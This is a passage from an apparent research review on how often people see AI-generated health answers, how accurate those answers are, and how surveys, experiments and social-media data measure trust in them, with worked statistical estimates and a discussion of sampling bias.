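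*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided that problem by using a browser extension that recorded the results page as it appeared. The participants were Americans recruited from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Two other teams ran searches themselves. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used queries from Google's daily lists of trending searches, and *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) used a fixed list drawn from older collections of real queries.

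| Study | Searches | Period | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Made by 900 US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 fixed queries, US results | August–September 2025 | 67% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Made by 770 US desktop users | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending US queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

Much of the spread is explained by how many queries were phrased as questions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 64.7% of questions produced an AI Overview, compared with 9.5% of other queries. The overall share of 13.7% implies that only about 8% of the trending queries were questions, compared with 66% of the queries in the list that Aral and colleagues used. If 66% of the trending queries had been questions, about 46% of all the trending queries would have produced an AI Overview.

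A health agency can therefore make little use of a single national percentage unless it knows how people phrase their health searches. The table also can't show growth, because each row uses different searches. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in late 2024 and in 2025, and the American share rose from 42% to 67%.

### The COVID-19 figure

Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues (2026) write in *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* that AI answered 1% of COVID-19 searches in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025. These percentages come from 74 of the test queries in a study by Aral and colleagues, so they don't measure how many of the public's COVID-19 searches produce an AI answer.

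All 74 queries were in English and mentioned "Covid" or "coronavirus". Aral and colleagues submitted them in October and November 2024 and in August and September 2025, through a commercial service that returns Google's results for a chosen location. They report a 5,600% increase in AI Overviews. Their chart covers only the seven countries where Google offered AI Overviews in 2024, although they describe the increase as worldwide. Submitting 74 queries in seven countries gives 518 results a year, and the reported increase is consistent with 6 overviews in the first year and 342 in the second.

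The queries did not change, so the increase must have come from Google, not the public. Aral and colleagues attribute it to American politics, particularly an executive order of January 2025 that ended federal efforts against online misinformation. The study can't date the change, which they say came "almost overnight", because its two rounds of searches were ten months apart. It is plausible that Google made a decision specific to COVID-19, because AI Overviews became only 42% more common for other health queries in the same countries. But the study weights every query equally, however often people type it, so its figures don't show what share of real COVID-19 searches AI now answers.

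### Why clicks reveal little about trust

People rarely open the sources cited in an AI Overview. In Pew's data, they clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an overview and on an ordinary result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one, though Pew counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds.

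Part of this gap could arise because overviews tend to appear for questions, which people may treat differently anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the Pew data, controlling for query form and each person's habits. For short queries that were not questions, the odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high when an overview was present. The difference in the odds of ending a session varied more with the type of query. When an overview was present, those odds were 61% higher for ordinary short queries, but only 18% higher for queries that began with a question word.

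Agarwal and Sen ran a randomized experiment to test whether AI Overviews cause people to click on fewer outside links. For two weeks, their extension hid the overviews from 374 people and left them in place for 396 others. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links per search when they could see it and 0.61 when they could not. On searches that triggered none, the two groups behaved alike. The effect came entirely from overviews at the top of the page. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, their later account of the experiment, reports a 39.8% reduction in clicks.

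Chatbots send even fewer people to other websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and for 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT answers many requests without consulting any website.

Not clicking on a source is weak evidence that someone believes the answer. People also clicked on nothing in most visits to pages without an AI Overview. And because people clicked on a source in the overview in only 1% of visits, a missing click reveals little. If half of all users doubted the overview they saw, and only doubters clicked on its sources, learning that someone did not click would raise the probability that they trust the answer from 50% to 50.5%.

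Instead of clicking on a source, people who doubt an AI overview can run a second search, go straight to a hospital's website, or ignore the overview. Some have no source to click on. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more", and Aral and colleagues found references in only half of the AI answers about COVID-19.

The experiment also measured trust directly. Hiding the overviews greatly changed how often people clicked, but after two weeks, people whose overviews had been hidden reported the same trust in AI-generated information and the same satisfaction with Google as people who had seen them. Trust may still influence clicks somewhat. When overviews were visible, participants who had rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5 beforehand clicked on 0.10 fewer links per search than the rest. The gap nearly vanished when overviews were hidden, as one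 would expect if trusting people rely on the overview, but the change in the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

Asking people at the moment they read an answer would work better. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) used a browser plugin to record each query, the AI Overview it produced and what the person did next. Participants then rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale in a questionnaire. A team could use the same method to ask about belief instead of satisfaction, then have experts check the answers to calculate over-trust and under-trust.

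### How often the answers are wrong

Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no support in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve. Because an unsupported claim may be true and a supported claim may repeat an error in its source, these figures don't measure how many of the claims were false.

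The percentage also depends on whether researchers count claims or answers. If they split every overview they collected into claims, each contained about 13. If contradictions were spread at random, 42% of overviews would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the true share should be lower, but it could easily be several times the 4.1% rate for claims.

Tests of other systems have produced much higher figures. Aral and colleagues cite a study by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, in which an early version of ChatGPT Search confidently gave wrong answers in 146 of 200 attempts to identify the source of a quotation. They also cite a 2025 audit of medical answers, in which about 30% of the claims made by even a top system were not supported by the sources it cited. These tests used older systems and different tasks, so their results can't meaningfully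 be averaged with those for AI Overviews.

Grading the websites an AI answer cites is easier than checking its claims, but it is a poor substitute. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source had little to do with whether the AI Overview represented it faithfully. They also found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites than ordinary results did, using a finer scale of credibility than Aral and colleagues, who found the opposite.

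An audit can judge every answer correctly and still mislead if its questions differ from the ones people ask. Lists of trending searches favor whatever is in the news that day, so a lasting worry such as back pain may seldom appear. Xu and colleagues ran each query from servers in Virginia, in a fresh browser with no history, whereas real users have histories and search from many places. People who talk to a chatbot also spread their question over several messages, leave out facts that matter, and mention others that don't. An auditor who sends a single clear question may get a better answer than a patient would, or a worse one if the patient's details would have helped.

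Test sets also tend to give rare and common questions equal weight. If a system is wrong on 2% of common questions and 20% of rare ones, a test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 11%. But if common questions make up 90% of real use, people receive wrong answers 3.8% of the time.

### An estimate for health searches

The number of times people read a wrong AI answer in Google's results can be written as

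exposures = queries × share answered by AI × error rate × share read.

Ricotta and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 billion health searches a day in 2019. Available figures for the share answered by AI include 42% of all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment and 58% of health queries on the question-heavy list that Aral and colleagues ran worldwide, so 50% is a reasonable middle value. We assume that 10% of answers contain a mistake that matters.

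Nobody has measured what share of overviews people read, but the experiment suggests a rough minimum. AI Overviews raised the share of searches without an outside click from 54% to 72%, so the overview changed what the person did in at least 18% of cases, presumably because they had read some of it, though some may have just failed to scroll past it. The middle estimate here for the share read is 50%.

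These assumptions give 1 billion × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 25 million exposures a day. The table's last column shows how the result changes when one factor varies across its plausible range and the others stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Exposures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health queries per day | 0.7 billion | 1 billion | 1.3 billion | 18–33 million |
| Share answered by AI | 30% | 50% | 80% | 15–40 million |
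| Error rate | 2% | 10% | 40% | 5–100 million |
| Share read | 20% | 50% | 90% | 10–45 million |

The error rate is the least certain factor by a wide margin. It would be 2% if it counted only mistakes serious enough to hurt someone, and 40% if it counted any answer with a detail that its own source contradicts. Nobody has measured the share of answers that people read, but it affects the total less because it can't exceed 100% and is probably not much below 20%. The estimate is under 1 million a day with all four factors at their lowest values and 374 million with all four at their highest.

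Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are unrelated. If people read overviews most carefully when they ask unusual questions, and AI most often gets those questions wrong, 25 million is too low. The figure is also a count of exposures, not people, so someone who searches five times about the same rash may be counted five times.

Chatbots would add to the total. If 5% of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages concern health, it receives about 130 million health messages a day. Each gets an AI answer, and people presumably read nearly all of these answers. At the same 10% error rate, that makes 13 million exposures to errors a day, about half as many as from Google, from roughly an eighth as many queries. ChatGPT's contribution has probably grown since then. Shi and colleagues note that in November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at one-fifth of Google's, counting only requests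 that trigger a web search.

Researchers could estimate the error rate more precisely by auditing answers to questions people actually asked. When Pew repeated its participants' searches, it collected the text of 12,593 AI Overviews. Ricotta and colleagues cite a figure of 7% for the share of Google searches that concerned health in 2019. If the same share applied to the overviews, about 880 would concern health. Doctors could check them all, and if 10% were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Those overviews date from 2025, so a current estimate would need a new panel.

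## Surveys and experiments on trust in AI answers

Logs and audits can show what AI systems told people, but researchers have to ask or test people to learn whether they believed it. Probability surveys are the closest thing to a ground truth for checking search and social-media data, because they also reach people who never post about AI or search for a chatbot by name. Experiments involve fewer people, but the experimenter knows which answers are wrong.

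Surveys can also be biased by who takes part. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults from June 2026. Of the panel members Pew invited, 86% responded, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers to match the population, but weighting can't fully correct for a trait such as interest in technology. If people who use chatbots for health were 20% more likely to take part than similar people who don't, the survey estimate would be 34% when the true figure was 30%. That error is more than twice the published margin of 1.8 points, which covers only sampling error.

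Respondents also can't report AI answers they didn't notice. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 32% said they had used AI for health advice, and 68% said they had used a search engine. KFF points out that many of the searchers may have read AI-generated results without looking for them. Survey questions about "AI tools or chatbots" therefore undercount exposure, probably by a lot.

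### How many people use AI for health information

Estimates of how many people use AI for health information depend heavily on the question. In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults how often they used AI tools or chatbots to find health information and advice, and 60% answered "occasionally" or more often. A month later, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as understanding lab results. The 26-point gap is far too large for sampling error to explain. The two surveys recruited people differently, but the wording probably matters more, because someone who had asked a chatbot about a health problem only once might still answer "occasionally".

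Two other surveys used different questions. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) asked about seven sources of health information, including chatbots, in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* Rock Health, a digital-health investment and advisory firm, reports its online survey in *The tortoise and the hare of care*. The firm matched its 8,000 respondents to the census on age, income and other characteristics, but doesn't describe them as a random sample.

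| Survey | Date | What it counted | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least "sometimes" | 22% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | October 2025 | The same, including "rarely" | 40% |
| Rock Health | December 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for health information | 32% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Sought health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
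| KFF | May 2026 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| KFF | May 2026 | The same, including "occasionally" | 60% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Readers can draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. The market-research firm EMARKETER published *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice* about the October survey and *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* about the December one. Both headlines are defensible. But plotting Pew's 40% from October and its 34% from June on one chart would show a decline that is probably caused by the wording.

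KFF asked the same question about frequency of use in June 2024 and May 2026, which makes the change easier to trust. The share of adults who used AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% to 29%, while the share who never did fell from 63% to 41%. People may interpret "occasionally" differently, but a shift of that size is hard to explain without real growth in use.

### How wording changes the answer about trust

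Questions about trust vary even more, although everyone who answered them in the surveys below uses AI for health. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults, which produced the lowest of the three figures from questions that mention trust. West Health is a nonprofit that works on aging and health care costs.

| Survey | Question to users | Answers counted as favorable | Share |
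|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | Trust AI tools to provide reliable health information | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" | 69% |
| Rock Health | Trust health information from chatbots | "Completely" or "somewhat" | 56% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | How helpful the information is | "Extremely" or "very" | 47% |
| West Health | Trust or distrust the accuracy of AI health information | "Strongly" or "somewhat" trust | 33% |
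| Pasquini and colleagues | How accurate the information is | "Extremely" or "very" | 18% |

Gallup's middle option explains part of the gap between KFF's 69% and Gallup's 33%. The Gallup question, as given in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, let people answer "neither trust nor distrust", and 33% of recent users did. If all of them had chosen trust without that option, the total would have been 66%, close to KFF's figure, though probably not all of them would have. Unlike KFF, Gallup also asked about accuracy, mentioned distrust in the question, and counted people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days rather than the past year.

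The 18% figure depends on which answers the researchers counted as trust. Another 23% of users called the information "not too" or "not at all" accurate, and most of the rest chose "somewhat accurate". Counting "somewhat accurate" as trust would raise the figure above 70%. Kikuchi and colleagues' results also depend on the cut-off, since 48% of users found the information "somewhat" helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. Helpfulness is also a weak guide to trust, because people can find an answer helpful without trusting it, for example as a list of things to ask a doctor about.

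The noun used in a survey question also matters. TUN's *Survey Reveals Growing Trust in AI-Generated Health Information Among Americans* reports that a majority of adults in an April 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey considered AI-generated health information reliable. That survey covered the general public, and in KFF's poll the public as a whole trusted AI much less than AI users did.

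None of these questions can reveal misplaced trust, because none mentions a particular answer. KFF came closest in May 2026, when it asked adults how confident they were that they could tell true from false health information from AI (KFF, 2026). Overall, 56% were very or somewhat confident. The share was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among the rest. But people who accept wrong answers without noticing would also say they were confident.

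### Users and non-users

People who use AI trust it much more than people who don't. In KFF's March poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Rock Health's figures were 56% and 15%.

The pattern extends beyond health and the United States. *Exploring temporal and cross-national patterns* (Greussing, Guenther and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of adults in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States about using ChatGPT to look up science. The same questionnaire went to 4,320 people in 2023 and 4,449 in 2024. In every country, people who used ChatGPT for science trusted generative AI more than non-users did. They also understood better how AI works and, with some exceptions, were more aware of its limits, so their greater trust wasn't simply naive. The samples came from commercial online panels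 with quotas for age, gender and education, so the results describe people who join such panels better than whole populations.

These surveys can't establish whether use builds trust or trust leads to use. Both probably happen. This matters for monitoring, because the make-up of each group changes as more people take up chatbots. KFF's figures imply that about 33% of all adults trusted AI for health information:

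0.29 × 69% + 0.71 × 18% ≈ 33%

Suppose the share of people who use AI rises from 29% to 40% and nobody's trust in AI changes. If 40% of the new users trust AI, they are less trusting than the existing users but more trusting than the remaining non-users.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users' share of adults | 29% | 40% |
| Trust among users | 69% | 61% |
| Trust among non-users | 18% | 14% |
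| Trust among all adults | 33% | 33% |

Trust falls in both groups, but a report that gave only those two trends would wrongly suggest that people had lost confidence. Newcomers joining a forum for ChatGPT users could create the same false impression. Unlike the forum, a survey includes both groups, so a researcher can check overall trust.

### What people say they do

People's stated trust in AI answers often doesn't match what they report doing with them. Rock Health asked people who had used chatbots for health what they did afterward. The most common actions were searching for more information (42%) and consulting a doctor, nurse or other professional (40%). Another 32% tried a new health behavior and 18% adjusted their medication. Health Populi (2026), a health-care blog, lists the other actions: 35% discussed what they had found with family or friends, 30% saved it, 26% advised someone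 else, and 22% made or changed an appointment.

In all, 81% of users took at least one action, while 56% said they trusted chatbots, so at least 25% acted without saying they trusted chatbots. But users who searched for more information may have been checking the answer because they doubted it.

Adjusting medication is the most worrying item, but the 18% figure is hard to interpret. The percentages add up to 245%, so those who did anything took about three actions each, and many of the 18% may have consulted a doctor first. The share who changed their medication without consulting a doctor could be anywhere from 0% to 18%. Rock Health also asked what people did after using a chatbot, which may differ from what the chatbot advised. To measure reliance, a survey would need to ask what the answer recommended and whether the person had already planned to do it.

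Gallup asked whether AI health information had caused people to skip a visit. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said the information or advice led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. Only 4% of these recent users strongly trusted its accuracy, so at least 10% reported skipping a visit without strong trust in the source. Some of the skipped visits were presumably unnecessary, so the figure measures reliance, only some of which is over-reliance. Respondents were also guessing at what they would otherwise have done.

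KFF found a similar gap over privacy in its March poll. While 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded their own medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% shared this concern.

People can distrust AI in general and still rely on a particular answer. A question about "AI" brings to mind jobs, deepfakes and the companies that run chatbots, while a person with a sore throat just wants to know whether to worry. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said wanting quick information or support was a major reason for using AI, and 19% said they couldn't afford to see a provider. Someone who believes a chatbot is right three times out of four might reasonably not call it "very accurate" but still try its suggestion of honey for a cough.

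Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. General attitude toward AI clearly matters, but some people used chatbots for health despite their concerns.

General attitudes can move in the opposite direction from use. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports that the share of Americans open to AI as part of their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in the latest Ohio State University survey. KFF's measure of monthly use rose by 12 points over roughly the same period. Both findings can be true because a person may want to ask a chatbot questions at home but not want a hospital to use AI on them. A social-media index of feelings about "health AI" would combine these two attitudes.

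### Experiments with true and false answers

The experiment by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero can be used to estimate both kinds of misplaced trust. Each of their Polish-speaking participants read two true and two false health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The false texts promoted urine therapy and stated that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need drugs. The true ones stated that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections and that soaking your feet in warm water can help reduce a fever. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

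The format did not significantly affect ratings of the true texts. The false texts averaged 2.17 in the article format, 2.56 in the chatbot format and 2.83 in the forum format. The forum ratings may have been highest because the forum showed a username that suggested health expertise. Conversation in general, rather than AI, may make false claims more believable.

These averages can be turned into rough estimates of over-trust and under-trust. Count people as accepting the false texts if their average rating for the two was above 3, and as rejecting the true texts if their average was below 3. An average of two ratings moves in steps of 0.5, so the dividing lines fall at 3.25 and 2.75. If the averages follow a bell curve with mean *M* and standard deviation *SD*, then

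over-trust = 1 − Φ((3.25 − *M*) / *SD*), using the false texts

under-trust = Φ((2.75 − *M*) / *SD*), using the true texts

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. For false texts in the chatbot format, *M* is 2.56 and *SD* is 0.86, so *z* is 0.80 and over-trust is 21%.

| Format | Mean rating, true texts | Mean rating, false texts | Over-trust | Under-trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
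| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 10% | 30% |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 21% | 34% |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 32% | 30% |

Over-trust was about twice as high for the chatbot as for the article. But with the chatbot, more people rejected true information than accepted false information. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants that found the same undue suspicion in digital media. *AI, Take the Wheel* also found that teams missed useful advice more often than they were misled by bad advice, though both rates were far lower. A health agency concerned only with over-trust would miss much of the problem.

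The percentages in the table are less certain than the ranking of the formats. If a neutral average counts as acceptance, over-trust rises to 41% for the chatbot and 25% for the article. The evidence for the foot-soaking claim is also limited, so some participants had good reason to doubt it, and under-trust was lower than it appears. The study used only four texts, four-fifths of the participants were women, and most of the people who entered the study were students. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero have published their data, so anyone can replace the bell-curve estimates with actual counts.

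Participants who often used language models were about as inclined to believe texts in the chatbot format as those who used them less (the correlation was 0.01). A sample of 146 people can't rule out a weak relationship, but the result doesn't support treating heavy use as a sign of gullibility or good judgment.

The researchers also excluded 49 people who misidentified the format they had read. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment about formats, but the reactions of such people also matter outside the laboratory.

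Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of health information and its label each affect trust. They showed people text written by professionals or by a language model and labeled it as human or AI, sometimes wrongly. In an online study, 142 participants trusted the AI-written text more than the human-written text, but trusted either kind less when it was labeled as AI. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings.

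This helps explain why surveys can find distrust among people who readily use AI answers. A survey question that mentions AI affects people somewhat as the label does, while people reading a fluent answer respond mostly to the text. Posts about "AI" probably have the same bias. Stated distrust of AI may be a particularly poor guide to whether people trust a summary at the top of a search page, since they may not think of it as AI.

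In the laboratory study, the researchers also recorded eye movements, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. Models trained on these measurements predicted whether a person reported high or low trust with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. They explained about a third of the variation in trust scores. The method might eventually detect hesitation that people don't report, but so far it only predicts questionnaire answers, and it requires equipment that population surveys can't use. The experiment also didn't vary whether the information was true, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced.

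*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that researchers don't yet measure trust, reliance and verification consistently, which makes results from different studies hard to combine. Concern about credibility was the most common barrier to use, reported in 13 of the studies, but this concern could be either healthy caution or too little trust.

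### Setting surveys beside posts, searches and logs

A proper test of a social-media index of trust would compare it, over many months, with survey answers about the same kind of trust from the same country and period. The closest attempts did not do this. Rafe and Das compared their search index with a survey question about awareness of AI, at only three points in time. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* used posts to study topics and stances, and a survey to study trust.

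The published figures allow a rougher comparison. For posts and for Gallup's recent users, the table gives the share expressing trust among those that expressed either trust or distrust. KFF's percentages are shares of everyone in the group.

| Source | Period | Trusting share |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about health AI on X | 2023 | 81% |
| Reddit posts about generative AI, labeled by GPT-5.1 | November 2022–June 2025 | 54% |
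| Reddit posts about generative AI, labeled by people | November 2022–June 2025 | 45% |
| West Health, recent users of AI for health | October–December 2025 | 49% |
| KFF, users of AI for physical health | February–March 2026 | 69% |
| KFF, all adults (calculated above) | February–March 2026 | 33% |

Reddit's two figures fall on either side of Gallup's, but this doesn't show that they are accurate, because the posts covered every use of AI, came from many countries and mostly predate the survey. Survey results for users range from 18% to 69%, so almost any index will be close to one of them. A researcher should therefore choose the survey question for comparison before looking at the index.

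The figure for X is too high to match any of these surveys. People who post about health AI are probably more likely to use it than the general public, but even if all of them had used it, KFF's rate would give only 69%. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as marketing, labeling errors, a broad definition of trust, or greater enthusiasm in 2023.

Trends are also hard to compare. In KFF's 2024 poll, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots. By May 2026 the share was 44%, though the later question was specifically about health information. Confidence seems to have grown, while people became less open to AI in their own care and Reddit posts about OpenAI became more negative. An index of posts could therefore track one kind of survey answer well and move in the opposite direction from another.

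Surveys of chatbot use help interpret search trends. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, report Pew's finding that 49% of American adults had used chatbots by 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The number of users grew by about 48%. If searches such as "is ChatGPT accurate" grew by less than that, searches per user fell. This comparison is rough because Pew's figure includes people who tried a chatbot once and never returned.

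Digital records can also expose errors in surveys. In May 2026, 7% of adults told KFF that they used AI for health information every day, and another 13% said at least once a week. By West Health's count, a quarter of American adults is 66 million people, so these answers imply at least 23 million users on an average day. If about 72% of them used ChatGPT, as Rock Health's figures suggest, then about 17 million Americans a day were asking it about health. In January, OpenAI had reported that more than 40 million people worldwide did so each day. Americans would then make up roughly 40% of the total, which seems high for a country with about 4% of the world's population. Use may have grown between January and May, but some people probably say "every day" when they mean "often".

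### Adding an experiment to a survey

A survey could measure misplaced trust directly by showing people real AI answers. Researchers could, for example, collect 100 answers to common health questions, half of them graded right by doctors and half graded wrong. Each of 1,000 randomly selected adults would read one right answer and one wrong one, without being told which was which, and say whether they believed each. The survey would estimate over-trust (believing wrong answers) and under-trust (not believing right ones) to within about 3 percentage points each, though weighting would widen those margins somewhat. With 100 answers, the results would depend less on a few odd claims than those of an experiment with four texts.

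Repeating the survey every few months with new AI answers would produce the time series that infodemiology lacks for AI. Results from two rounds would have to differ by more than about 4 or 5 points for the change to be clearly more than chance. Some of any change would come from the answers themselves, since newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Reusing some old answers in each round would help separate changes in the public from changes in the models.

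Participants would be reading answers to other people's questions, with nothing at stake, so the results would be a better measure of whether people believe AI answers than of whether they rely on them. The researchers would also have to correct the false answers afterward, as Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero did. Those corrections might make participants more careful in later rounds, which is a reason to recruit new respondents for each round.

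## Who is missing from search and social-media data

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her blood pressure tablets and doubts the answer. For her doubt to appear in a collection of posts like the one Wass and colleagues analyzed, she has to post about it on X, in English, using the researchers' search terms. To count toward her country's total, she must also state a location on her profile. Each requirement excludes some people. If those people trust AI more or less than the people who remain, the result will be wrong however many posts the researchers collect.

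### From the population to the post

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency (ITU, 2026). Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites ITU figures showing that 93% of people are online in high-income countries but only 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in towns and cities but 63% in the countryside. People who are offline can't open a chatbot, so their absence matters little in a study of chatbot users. It matters more in a study of the whole public, because a relative or a clinic can pass on an AI answer to someone who has never been online.

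Most of the studies of posts about AI used X or Reddit, which far fewer people use than the largest platforms. In 2025, 21% of American adults used X and 26% used Reddit, compared with 84% for YouTube and 71% for Facebook, according to Pew survey figures reported in PRSA's *The Most Popular Social Media Sites; a New Role for TikTok Influencers* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) found that YouTube and Facebook were still the most widely used. Each platform's users also differ from the public. About 40% of college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025). More Americans use WhatsApp (32%) than X or Reddit, but conversations there are mostly private.

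Many people who use a platform seldom write on it. Pew Research Center found that 10% of adults use X every day, and using it can mean just reading. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) cites a survey in which 33% of American social media users said they post at least once a day.

The search terms then exclude many of the posts that people do write. A post that said "ChatGPT got my blood pressure tablets wrong" would not have entered Wass and colleagues' collection because it lacks the word "health". A company's announcement of an AI product for "digital health" would have qualified. Such terms are more likely to match posts about health AI as a subject than patients' descriptions of what happened to them, which may partly explain why marketing and conference announcements were so common in the collection.

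Wass and colleagues also excluded posts that weren't in English, because language models classify many other languages less reliably. They cite an earlier analysis in which 72% of tweets about ChatGPT were in English, so a study limited to English might miss more than a quarter of the posts worldwide, and nearly all of them in some countries.

Of the posts with a sentiment label, 39.68% came from users who did not disclose a location. About 11.2% of these posts were negative about health AI, compared with 8.3% of posts with a known location, so a regional comparison leaves out a disproportionate share of the negative posts. The World Health Organization's African Region has more than a billion people but supplied only 10,624 posts, under 3% of the total.

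Search data have similar gaps. *Global information-seeking behavior of air pollution and cardiovascular disease* (Akhter, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used English terms throughout to keep countries comparable and dropped countries with too few searches, which left 27. It highlights seven for high search interest: the Philippines, Australia, Nepal, Kenya, Ghana, Canada and Ireland. English is an official or dominant language in all of these except Nepal, so the ranking may show where people search in English as much as where they worry about air pollution. A map of searches for "is ChatGPT accurate" would have the same problem.

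### Posts and people

A count of posts gives the most weight to the people who post most. In a hypothetical example, 900 people each post about AI once a month, and 60% of them trust it. Another 100 people each post 30 times a month, and 30% of them trust it. Of the 1,000 people, 57% trust AI, but only 37% of the 3,900 posts express trust.

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses two large probability surveys to compare X's users with its most active posters. In 2024, slightly more users had voted Democratic than Republican, but weighting them by how often they posted about politics produced a modest Republican majority. In 2020, the same weighting had given Democrats a lead of about 45 percentage points. Many Democrats still visited X in 2024 but had mostly stopped posting.

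A swing that large can move an index of trust in AI even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 40% of Democrats' posts about AI express trust and 60% of Republicans' posts do. If Democrats' share of the posts falls from 72.5% to 47.5%, roughly the swing Törnberg found, the share of posts that express trust rises from 45.5% to 50.5%. The swing in posts about AI may have been smaller, because the surveys asked only about political posting.

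Averaging each user's posts, as Zhou and colleagues did in their study of vaccines, stops frequent posters from dominating but doesn't account for people who never post. Törnberg found that the people who posted most about politics had the strongest feelings for one party and against the other, and that this link grew stronger between 2020 and 2024 while posting declined overall. If opinions about AI follow the same pattern, people with mild or mixed views will be the hardest to find.

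### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far the average of a sample is from the average of the population:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population included in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion across the population. For a yes-or-no opinion that half the population holds, σ is 0.5. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between holding the opinion and being included in the data. In a random sample ρ is close to zero, because holding the opinion does not affect anyone's chance of selection.

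The formula follows from algebra and holds for any sample. The error equals the covariance between being recorded and holding the opinion, divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, σ and √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so dividing by *f* gives the formula.

Suppose 260,000 of 260 million adults post about whether they trust AI answers, so *f* is 0.001. Let ρ be 0.005 and σ be 0.5. Then

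error = 0.005 × √999 × 0.5 = 0.079

If 50% of adults trust AI answers, about 58% of the posters will. A researcher who treated the 260,000 posters as a random sample would report 58% with a margin of error of only 0.2 percentage points.

Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen people would give an estimate with the same typical error. Setting the squared error equal to the variance of a random sample, σ²/*n*, and ignoring a tiny correction, gives

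*n* = *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²) = 0.001 / (0.999 × 0.000025) ≈ 40

The 260,000 posters are therefore worth about 40 random respondents.

Here, a correlation of 0.005 between trusting AI and posting about it means that 116 of every 100,000 people who trust AI post, compared with 84 of every 100,000 who don't trust it. Those who trust it are 38% more likely to post, which is plausible for enthusiasts. The correlation is tiny despite this difference because almost nobody in either group posts.

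Whether a larger collection would help depends on how it grows. The table assumes that 50% of adults trust AI.

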